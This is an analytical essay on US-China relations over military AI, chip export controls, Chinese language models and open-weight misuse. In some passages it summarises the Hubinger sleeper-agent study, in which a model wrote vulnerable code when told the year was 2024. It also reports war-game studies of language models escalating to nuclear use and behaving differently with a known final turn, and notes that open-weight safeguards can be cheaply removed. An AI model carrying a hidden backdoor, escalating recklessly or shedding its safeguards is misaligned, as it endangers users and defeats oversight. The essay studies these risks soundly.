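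Each government can find this danger in its own forces by tracing the steps from sensor to missile and checking whether anything can launch without a person acting. This audit doesn't require knowing how good the software is. A rival can't carry out the same audit, which the analyst notes separately as a verification problem.

The easier rating covers only the launch decision. Faults are much harder to find in software that sorts warning data or recommends a response to a president, as they are in other decision aids. The harm could be just as great, so Qi's table predicts racing over such software. Qi can therefore expect rivalry in military command generally even while two rivals agree about the launch decision.

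### From Lima to Shenzhen

The United States had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly invited China and Russia to do the same.

When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, both governments reported that the two leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, but set no rule for anything other than nuclear use.

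A broader text divided the nuclear powers a year later. In the autumn of 2025, a UN General Assembly committee passed a resolution demanding human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications. According to the United Nations, the vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against the resolution, but China did not.

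The American vote does not necessarily contradict Lima, because the two texts differ. The resolution's operative paragraphs, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), cover communications as well as the launch decision, and describe human control as a requirement "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". A nuclear power could object to either point without wanting a machine to make the launch decision.

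The November 2026 agreement in Shenzhen seems to go beyond nuclear weapons, but how far is unclear because Treasury Secretary Bessent described its scope in different ways. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", which would cover a single drone strike. In the same sentence he said that SI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later he said that no "major military operation" should start without a human. These narrower wordings might not cover a single strike.

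"SI" is also vague. It stands for "super intelligence", which the White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). If the term keeps its usual meaning of an AI that surpasses people, the promise might not cover the fairly simple recognition software on a drone.

The Chinese account is different. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. In Xinhua's Russian-language account, Xi says that the two countries should coordinate more closely on AI, prevent risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's description, but it is a statement by Xi about AI in general and does not specifically mention military decisions.

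Trump described something looser still. He told NBC it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition" (quoted in BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). On the same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. According to a headline in Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

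Suppose a commander approves 500 targets in the morning, and software decides when and how to hit each one over the following week. A human has been involved, but not in the decision to fire at a building after a family has entered it. Some ships' defensive guns can already fire at incoming missiles by themselves once a sailor switches them to automatic. The Lima statement and the accounts of Shenzhen do not specify whether switching on such a system is enough human involvement, how long a person must have to consider a decision, or how either country could check that the other was keeping its word.

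### Why autonomous weapons are harder to judge

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention, according to UN guidance cited in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). In AI-aided targeting, software proposes targets and a person approves them. The difference can be small in practice if the person has little time or information to assess each target.

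Even simple automation has failed in ways its designers did not expect. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had misidentified the aircraft as missiles, and its operators, who had learned to trust it, had seconds to overrule it. Tests of the radar alone could not have shown how tired crews would behave with many friendly aircraft overhead.

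Autonomous weapons are also hard to test against a rival's systems. If the United States and China each have 20 kinds, there are 400 possible encounters between an American type and a Chinese one. Neither country can test any of these encounters with both sides' real software. Each can only simulate what it thinks the other has built, and an update could make that simulation out of date.

Most individual errors would do limited harm. A drone that hits the wrong truck might kill a few people, which would be "substantial" harm on Saeri and colleagues' scale. The higher rating applies because the parties are nuclear rivals, whose commanders might have only minutes to decide whether a mistaken attack was the start of a war.

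Cyber operations have similar problems. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the United States and Britain attributed to the Russian military, spread from Ukrainian computers to companies around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage. Its victims included the Russian oil company Rosneft. AI can now do much of the work in an attack. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, and that the model had carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation. A government that discovers such an intrusion may not be able to tell whether its purpose is espionage or sabotage, or whether a person chose the latest step.

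### What the two countries are building

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. It cost roughly $1 billion over two budget years but delivered only hundreds of systems on time. The Pentagon nevertheless asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in the 2026 fiscal year, and for more than $50 billion for drones and autonomous warfare in 2027. These are requests rather than spending, but the increase is too large to dismiss as routine replacement.

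The United States also buys software that helps people choose targets. One example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images and other intelligence. In 2025 the government raised the ceiling on the Maven contract to about $1.3 billion.

China publishes a total defence budget, about 1.9 trillion yuan (roughly $275 billion) for 2026, but no figure for AI. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, found 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts awarded by the Chinese military in 2023 and 2024. The notices named 1,560 organisations, including many young private companies. The count is a minimum because secret contracts would not appear. In January 2026 Chinese state television showed a system that it said let one soldier supervise more than 200 drones. The demonstration is little evidence of how the drones would perform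 against jamming.

These figures cannot show which country is ahead, because the American ones are budget requests and contract ceilings, while the Chinese ones are counts of contracts whose value is unknown.

### Use in recent wars

*UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that the growing use of autonomous weapons, mainly drones, in Ukraine, Lebanon, Iran and elsewhere has brought new calls for a treaty. It is often hard to establish what a weapon's software did. A UN panel reported in 2021 that fighters in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which were programmed to attack without a data link to their operators, but it did not say whether any drone had killed someone after choosing its own target.

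The evidence from Ukraine is clearer. Russian jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so Ukrainian companies have added software that guides the drone over the last stretch to a target the pilot has chosen. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, 2025) estimates that the software raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. An army at the lower rate needs about five times as many drones for the same number of hits. No army at war would readily give up this software, and its enemy has a strong reason to copy it.

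In Gaza, the dispute is over how much the people in charge decided. Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine's *"Lavender"* about a system that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10 percent of cases. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officers' account is right, a rule requiring human involvement would have permitted the system.

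### The talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that limits arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Campaigners were already complaining about obstruction, and Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes the philanthropic group Lex International naming the United States, Russia, India and Israel among the main opponents of treaty negotiations.

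The members met again in Geneva in November for a review conference. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked them to move towards a binding agreement, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned in its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026) that they had to act to preserve human control over the use of force. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries led the effort to get a binding protocol. According to JURIST, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a protocol or were open to negotiating one.

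The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an "instrument". The members will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, so no country has to change any weapon before 2029. The Swiss chairman called the outcome a significant step forward, while the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described the effort to set rules as having run aground.

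The General Assembly decides by majority, so more ambitious texts pass there, but its resolutions are not binding. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons won 164 votes in committee in 2023, with Russia and India among the five against and China abstaining. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) reports that Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed the 2024 resolution, while China abstained again. The full Assembly adopted a third on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Another won 163 votes in October 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support has been high and almost flat for four years, and the countries that build the most advanced weapons have been over-represented among those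 that did not vote in favour.

China's position is harder to classify than its abstentions suggest. It has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. But it defines these as weapons that nobody can stop once they have started, kill indiscriminately and learn beyond what their makers expected. Few armies would want such a weapon, and a drone that chose its own targets but could be switched off would fall outside the definition.

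A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has also lost support. Both the United States and China endorsed a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of 20 voluntary principles, which included clear chains of command and human responsibility for weapons. The United States and China did not sign, and by refusing even voluntary principles they are avoiding commitments that could limit their military use of AI.

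### The United States and Russia

Qi treats American and Russian policies on autonomous weapons as a case in which two parties rate a harm differently and the risk is hard to identify. Good evidence from 2023 and 2024 supports this classification. A Pentagon directive updated in January 2023 requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that senior officials review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The United States promoted its own voluntary declaration and supported the UN resolutions that Russia opposed.

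The votes have since converged. In 2025 the United States opposed a resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one the year before, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. American diplomats said the text risked leading towards global governance of the technology, a path they called "unwelcome and unhelpful".

At the 2026 review conference, the United States and Russia both opposed a mandate for a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia said that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and it raised procedural objections. It also cited an earlier paper in which it had argued that humanitarian concerns must be balanced against defence interests.

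The American votes of 2024 and 2025 were cast under different presidents, and autonomous weapons did not become less dangerous between them. The votes are therefore a poor measure of how severe either government thinks the harm could be, and may mainly reflect each government's view of treaties. Qi also expects unequal precautions to breed suspicion, but the Geneva talks offer little sign of that. The two governments look more like competitors who each want to remain free to build. An analyst could better judge whether their ratings differ by comparing which weapons each army lets fire without approval and what tests it requires first.

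### What war games suggest about escalation

No war between AI-equipped great powers has happened, so some researchers use simulations. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models. In each game, copies of one model played eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, and on each turn a country could choose from 27 kinds of action, from negotiation to nuclear attack. The games began in peace, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. All five models escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. The worst results came from a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, so it would be a poor choice for military use.

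Newer models also escalated. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games, though all-out nuclear war was rare. The models never used any of their eight options for backing down, which ranged from small concessions to surrender.

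The most useful result for rating identifiability is that GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply in games with a known final turn. A tester who had tried only open-ended games could have judged it a cautious adviser. Payne found this weakness by varying one condition, but an army might have to vary thousands to find others.

A high rate of nuclear use is hard to interpret without knowing how people would play the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared teams drawn from 214 national security experts with teams simulated by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups chose broadly similar strategies, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices changed more with the details of the scenario. Telling a model that its players were strict pacifists made surprisingly little difference.

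Uncrewed weapons might also make some crises safer. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Lin-Greenberg gave national security professionals scenarios in which an enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. The participants retaliated less for the drone, since nobody had died. But a government that expects a mild response may be quicker to shoot drones down, or to send them where it would never risk a pilot.

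None of these games gave software control of real forces, and their players faced no real consequences. The games are better evidence that escalation is hard to predict than of how likely it is.

### Do the two relations match the predictions?

American and Chinese behaviour on autonomous weapons looks much like racing and confrontation. Spending is rising, both countries stayed out of the A Coruña declaration, and the United States has cited China as a reason to build such weapons. When Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, she said it would help overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. Replicator is thus a response to Chinese strength in general more than to a Chinese advance in AI. The war in Ukraine has also persuaded armies everywhere to buy drones, so some of the spending would have happened without US-Chinese rivalry.

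Bessent's account of Shenzhen is hard to reconcile with this classification. If the two countries have agreed to involve a human in every military decision that uses AI, they have accepted a strict limit while the danger is still hard to identify, which Qi's table would not have predicted. If the promise covers only "major" operations, it restricts very little that either army was planning. The second reading is more likely, given how differently the two governments and Trump described the agreement.

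The behaviour of the United States and China on nuclear launch fits regulatory risk control, because their Lima promise is negative cooperation between rivals. They have since also agreed on a channel for AI incidents.

But the nuclear promise may have required little of either government. American policy already required a human decision, and Chinese leaders, who insist on the Communist Party's absolute control of the army, had little reason to hand their most powerful weapons to a machine. If neither government wanted to automate launch, the promise made in Lima changed nothing, and both could readily have made it without fearing a shared danger.

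This is a strong objection, though automated launch has had supporters. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system meant to let a few surviving officers retaliate if an attack had killed the leadership. In 2019 two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States develop its own automated response because faster missiles were leaving presidents too little time. China also took months to accept a promise that supposedly required it to give up nothing, though it may have been seeking something in return. Even a promise that requires no sacrifice can help if it stops one country from automating out of fear that the other already has, provided that each believes the other.

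A step that required both governments to give up more would be better evidence. It would have to concern the launch decision itself. Qi's theory predicts little cooperation on AI in early warning, so a refusal to cooperate there would fit both explanations. The two governments could, for example, brief each other on which people must act before a missile can be launched. Each would reveal something about how its forces work, which neither would do merely to repeat an existing policy.

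## Worked case: large language models and the chips behind them

Large language models, which power chatbots and many AI agents, learn to predict text from huge amounts of writing. Qi classifies the contest between the United States and China over these models as racing and confrontation. Some Americans argue that whichever country wins the AI race will dominate the world's future development. In 2021 Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said that China must not decide the rules for AI. Qi also points to American limits on exchanges, chip controls, and pressure on other countries to choose a side.

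Qi's last piece of evidence is the reaction to DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model it said matched OpenAI's o1. It had put the cost of the final training run for the underlying model at about $5.6 million, which left out research, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. A week after the release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day because investors feared that developers would need fewer chips. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American companies. Qi thinks the episode made Washington more inclined to compete and to control technology.

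All of this is evidence of behaviour, most of it American. Qi does not separately show that the models could do severe harm or that the danger is hard to identify. If an analyst infers those ratings from the race, using them to explain the race is circular.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 10 to 15 percent on Bloomberg Intelligence's measure in the year before the summer of 2026, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The gap fell to 6 percent in June, and then to 3 percent in October after DeepSeek released its V4.1 Flash model. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind. Epoch AI and CAISI had found a longer lag of seven or eight months.

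A gap in test scores does not reliably show how many months one model is behind another. If two models score 90 and 87, the weaker one is about 3 percent behind, but its developer might need a month or a year to gain those three points.

The gap was much wider in cyber skills. In the British and American government test of July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In September an American developer said that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai) could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

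The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. But the committee's own example suggests a lag of about five months. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimated in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks.

### The gap in computing power

Chinese developers have come this close with much less computing power. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei-owned site in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the computers could draw, and Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the site holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of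 the older 910B. A 910C has roughly 76 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's H100, so the site is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s.

Horinger has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The estimate for Horinger is uncertain, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. But Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the American site at 1,475,000 in late November, so even the top of that range would be under 10 percent of the American site's capacity.

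One data centre is an imperfect guide to a whole country, and Cottier and Bye think two others in China may be slightly larger. But national figures support the same conclusion. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States, including ordinary data centres as well as AI ones. China has nearly half as much capacity as the United States to house and power computers, so its shortage is mainly of good chips.

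### How chip controls work

American export law requires a licence to sell certain chips to China, and the Commerce Department can refuse it. The controls also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so a Taiwanese factory cannot freely make them for a Chinese customer. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the system, says the aim is to restrict chips critical for military advantage.

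Officials decide which chips to restrict partly by a score:

score = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each value

The main limit is 4,800. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit values, so it scores about 15,800. Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China, does 296 trillion and scores about 2,400.

The first rules, in October 2022, restricted a chip only if it had both a high score and fast links to other chips. Nvidia therefore sold China the H800, which calculated about as fast as an H100 for most AI work but had slower links. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train the model underlying R1. The October 2023 rules changed the thresholds and added measures against circumvention (Thompson Hine, 2023). They replaced the link-speed test with one that compares a chip's score with its area, so that companies could not get the same power by combining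 smaller chips.

Washington also restricts what China needs to make its own chips. In December 2024 it added controls on chip-making equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI chips fast enough to avoid leaving them idle. In January 2025, after chips made by TSMC had turned up in Huawei processors, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule on the checks that chip factories and packaging companies should make. Its stated aim was to help them comply with the controls.

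### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

| Date | American decision |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, which stops sales to China |
| July–August 2025 | Agrees to license the H20 again, in return for 15 percent of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Trump announces that Nvidia may sell China the H200, in return for 25 percent |
| May 2026 | Clears ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but Beijing holds up the purchases |
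| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in other countries |

The H200 has about the same score as the H100 and more than six times the score of the H20. Washington stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, then agreed eight months later to allow sales of the much stronger H200.

The November 2026 rule deals with remote access. A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can instead rent time on one in Malaysia. Data centres anywhere now need a licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China, as *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* reports. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the department sees an unusually high risk of diversion to China. The rule also formally ended the Biden administration's worldwide licensing system, 18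 months after the Trump administration stopped enforcing it.

The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes pressure on the Commerce Department over reports that it had ignored chip smuggling. During the delay in replacing the Biden rule, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached data centres used by Chinese AI companies. The Trump administration was also divided over foreign chip sales, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). The timing of the curbs may therefore reflect Washington politics as much as any new danger from Chinese models. Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the curbs "economic coercion".

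The rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies because, the department says, they do not pose the same threat to national security. The department is rating risk by use, much as Qi recommends. But Alibaba, an online retailer, also builds some of China's strongest models, and an inspector would find it hard to tell whether a rented chip was being used to recommend products or to train the next version of Qwen.

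### Do the controls slow China?

The best evidence that they do is China's shortage of chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia, and argue that the controls restrict its most important ways of catching up. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

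In September 2026, Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because Chinese demand already exceeded supply, according to Shilov (2026) in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Some buyers also take considerable risks to get American chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia.

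Loosening the controls could make a large difference. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* includes a forecast of three million H200s, which would have about the computing power of 37 Horingers. The forecast assumes that Beijing would let companies buy that many, but its conduct in May 2026 makes this doubtful.

People who think the controls backfire point to China's growing use of its own chips. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) reports that Z.ai, which is on an American trade blacklist, has finished a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips run popular models and are beginning to power training, which is more demanding. According to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, a Huawei executive has said that Chinese chip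 companies have largely overcome the American curbs, though Huawei has an obvious interest in saying so.

Training remains the weak point for Chinese chips. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible. The software for Chinese chips is unreliable and badly documented, so Epoch AI, in *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute*, expects developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

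Both sides can be partly right. Blocking Nvidia's sales gives Huawei a protected home market and the money to improve, but also blocking memory and chip-making machines limits how many chips Huawei can sell there. A government that wanted to delay China's self-reliance might therefore sell it chips and withhold the machines. American policy briefly looked like this in 2026, but Beijing was reluctant to buy. China had been subsidising its chip industry for years before the October 2022 controls, so they cannot be the only reason for its progress.

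It is harder to tell whether the chip controls have slowed Chinese models, because nobody can observe how far ahead or behind those models would be without the controls. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much computing as the year before to train a model of a given ability. A laboratory with one twenty-fifth of its rival's computing would then need almost three years to match the rival's present model, since 3 × 3 × 3 is 27. Chinese laboratories are less than a year behind. National chip output is only a rough guide to what one laboratory can use, but the smaller gap suggests that Chinese laboratories make up for scarce chips in other ways, such as designing more efficient models, renting or smuggling chips, and learning from American models.

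### Training on a rival's answers

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a great many questions, collects the replies, and trains another model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model, which the leading American companies' terms of use forbid.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had signs DeepSeek had done this. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The House Homeland Security Committee says that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks in this way, and concludes that much of China's apparent progress depends on this practice. DeepSeek has denied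 part of the charge. It told reviewers of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning, though web pages in the training data might have contained AI-written text.

The evidence that companies copied is stronger than the evidence of how much copying helped them. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, and a count of exchanges does not show how much a model improved. Distillation works better for catching up than for overtaking, so it cannot easily explain why Zhipu's GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for coding agents in June 2026. It also would not account for the more efficient model designs that Chinese laboratories have published.

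Even if distillation explains only part of the progress, it weakens the chip controls, because a laboratory can learn from an American model without owning the chips that trained it. Distillation is also hard to police. A company can look for suspicious patterns of questions, but proxies hide who is asking. Finding traces of ChatGPT's style in a rival's model proves little, because the web now contains so much text that ChatGPT wrote.

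### Three relations instead of one

"The United States and China on language models" is too broad to rate because it covers uses as different as answering hotel guests' questions and hacking banks. The table divides it into three narrower relations.

| | Training stronger models | Commercial use | Criminal misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | United States and China | American companies and Chinese developers | United States and China |
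| Technology | The next frontier models | Chinese open-weight models | Open-weight models with strong cyber skills |
| Use | Gaining a lead, including in military uses | Answering customers and summarising their calls | Attacks on banks by criminals or terrorists |
| Stage | Research | Operation | Deployment, when a developer publishes the weights |
| Risk level | Higher | Lower | Higher |
| Identifiability | Harder | Easier | Easier |
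| Predicted type | Racing and confrontation | Joint development | Regulatory risk control |

The race to train stronger models fits its predicted type well. Testers cannot yet show that a frontier model is safe, and neither government can see what the other's laboratories will produce next. The competition is also mutual. China's State Council has ordered the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state funds and subsidised computing help leading Chinese developers keep operating at a heavy loss, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

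But much of the fear in this race is that the rival will succeed, not that its models are faulty. R1 alarmed Washington because it worked, and no safety test would have eased that concern. If states mainly fear falling behind, better tests may not move the relation towards joint precautions, although Qi's theory predicts that they would.

### American companies on Chinese models

Commercial use looks very different from a race, since American companies rely on Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. These models help with about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and one of them summarises roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it spent at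 least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model in the 30 days to early October 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

This use across a border is deep, but it is not joint development. Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none. A company can download a free model without adjusting its conduct to the developer's or even contacting the developer. The patent agreement between Qualcomm and Huawei is a better example of positive cooperation, because each company gave the other something.

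Washington has moved the other way. In October it issued an order against DeepSeek in civilian agencies, and a month later the two House committee chairmen warned about dependence. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) says the investigation also examined whether American policy leaves companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

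Some of this disagreement disappears if the analyst looks at what each model is used for. A bad summary of a complaint about a holiday flat does little harm, and staff can compare it with the original. Because Airbnb runs the model on American servers, customers' data is also much less likely to go straight to China. A model that writes software for a tax office or a power company could do far more damage.

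A deliberate flaw in such a model might also be very hard to find. In 2024 researchers led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that a developer could hide such a flaw, but it is not evidence that any Chinese developer has done so. It still supports a higher and harder rating for sensitive uses, and the federal ban on DeepSeek fits that rating.

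The chairmen's warning about dependence is different because it also covers harmless uses. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system would take six months. Some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company that already has the weights can keep running them, so a cut-off would hurt it gradually, as its old model fell behind. This danger is indirect and long-term. An analyst who considered it the most important would rate the risk from even customer service as lower but harder to identify, and would predict cautious separation.

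Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) rejected the chairmen's account, calling the inquiry politically motivated and saying such actions would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The higher costs are plausible, since DoorDash and Airbnb chose these models when they could have bought American ones.

### Misuse by criminals and terrorists

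In late September and early October 2026, attackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks within days. According to public reports cited by the US House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing computer defences that ran on a DeepSeek model. Anyone can download such a tool and use it just as easily against Chinese banks, although the committee presents the case as a warning about Chinese AI.

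Developers can check for this danger before publishing a model by testing whether the model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. UK AISI and CAISI ran this kind of test on Kimi K3. Once the weights are published, nobody can recall them or see who is using them, and someone can remove the safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing time. Because the risk is easier to identify than to control, action should come before release.

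Qi's table predicts joint precautions here, and Beijing has good reasons to want them. Its officials were already worried that Chinese networks were vulnerable to tools like Mythos. The September 2026 summit set up a channel for AI incidents, and the two governments have begun to discuss model testing. But these steps have not stopped Chinese companies from publishing stronger models.

One reason may be that China would give up more than the United States under a limit on publishing. China's leading developers depend on open-weight models to win users abroad, whereas the leading American companies keep their best models closed. Suppose a joint limit would spare each country 10 units of harm, but China would lose 6 units by publishing less and the United States would lose 1. China would gain 4 overall and the United States 9. In Grieco's formula, the agreement is then worth 4 − 5k to China,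 so Beijing would refuse it if k were 1, even though the agreement would make China safer. Compensation, such as access to American tools for defending networks, might persuade Beijing to accept.

### Does the type follow from the risk?

No single label fits language models. "Racing and confrontation" describes the effort to train stronger models, but an analyst who applied it to everything would overlook the American companies that rely on Qwen and the danger criminals pose to both countries.

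The evidence gives less support to Qi's claim that risk determines the type of relation. Washington blocked the H20 in April 2025 and agreed in July to license it again, although the chip had not changed. Qi could reply that risk level depends partly on perception and that the administration's perception had changed. But in the meantime the administration had also been bargaining with Beijing over rare earths, and it wanted a share of the sales. Without evidence of a change in perception other than the change in policy, Qi's reply could explain any decision.

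How a model is described matters most in commercial use. Airbnb treats Qwen as a cheap tool, while the House chairmen compare such models to Huawei's telephone equipment. They are looking at much the same facts but emphasising different harms. In criminal misuse, both governments get a similar warning from the tests, however they describe the problem, but they still disagree about who should bear the burden of acting on it.

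Governments' descriptions do not explain everything either. American officials reacted more strongly to R1, which came close to American models, than to the many weaker Chinese models before it, so talk of winning was not enough to produce confrontation. Technical change seems to have caused the alarm, while politics had much to do with which chips Washington then allowed companies to sell.

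## Worked case: green technology and the energy used by computing

Software that spots crop disease and the electricity used to run it seldom do severe harm. Qi rates both as lower risk but puts them in different cells. AI in green industry counts as joint development, because ordinary tests can find most faults in farm or factory software. The energy used by computing counts as cautious separation, because Qi thinks its effects are hard to identify and do not directly threaten national security.

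### What the green projects did

Qi's farming example is a South Korean aid programme in Kenya. Qi describes smart farming as the use of AI to monitor crops, water them precisely and forecast pests, with partners sharing data, models and standards. Qi cites an OECD case study, *Empowering marginalised communities*, but its summary describes training and support for groups of women and other poor farmers, and does not mention AI.

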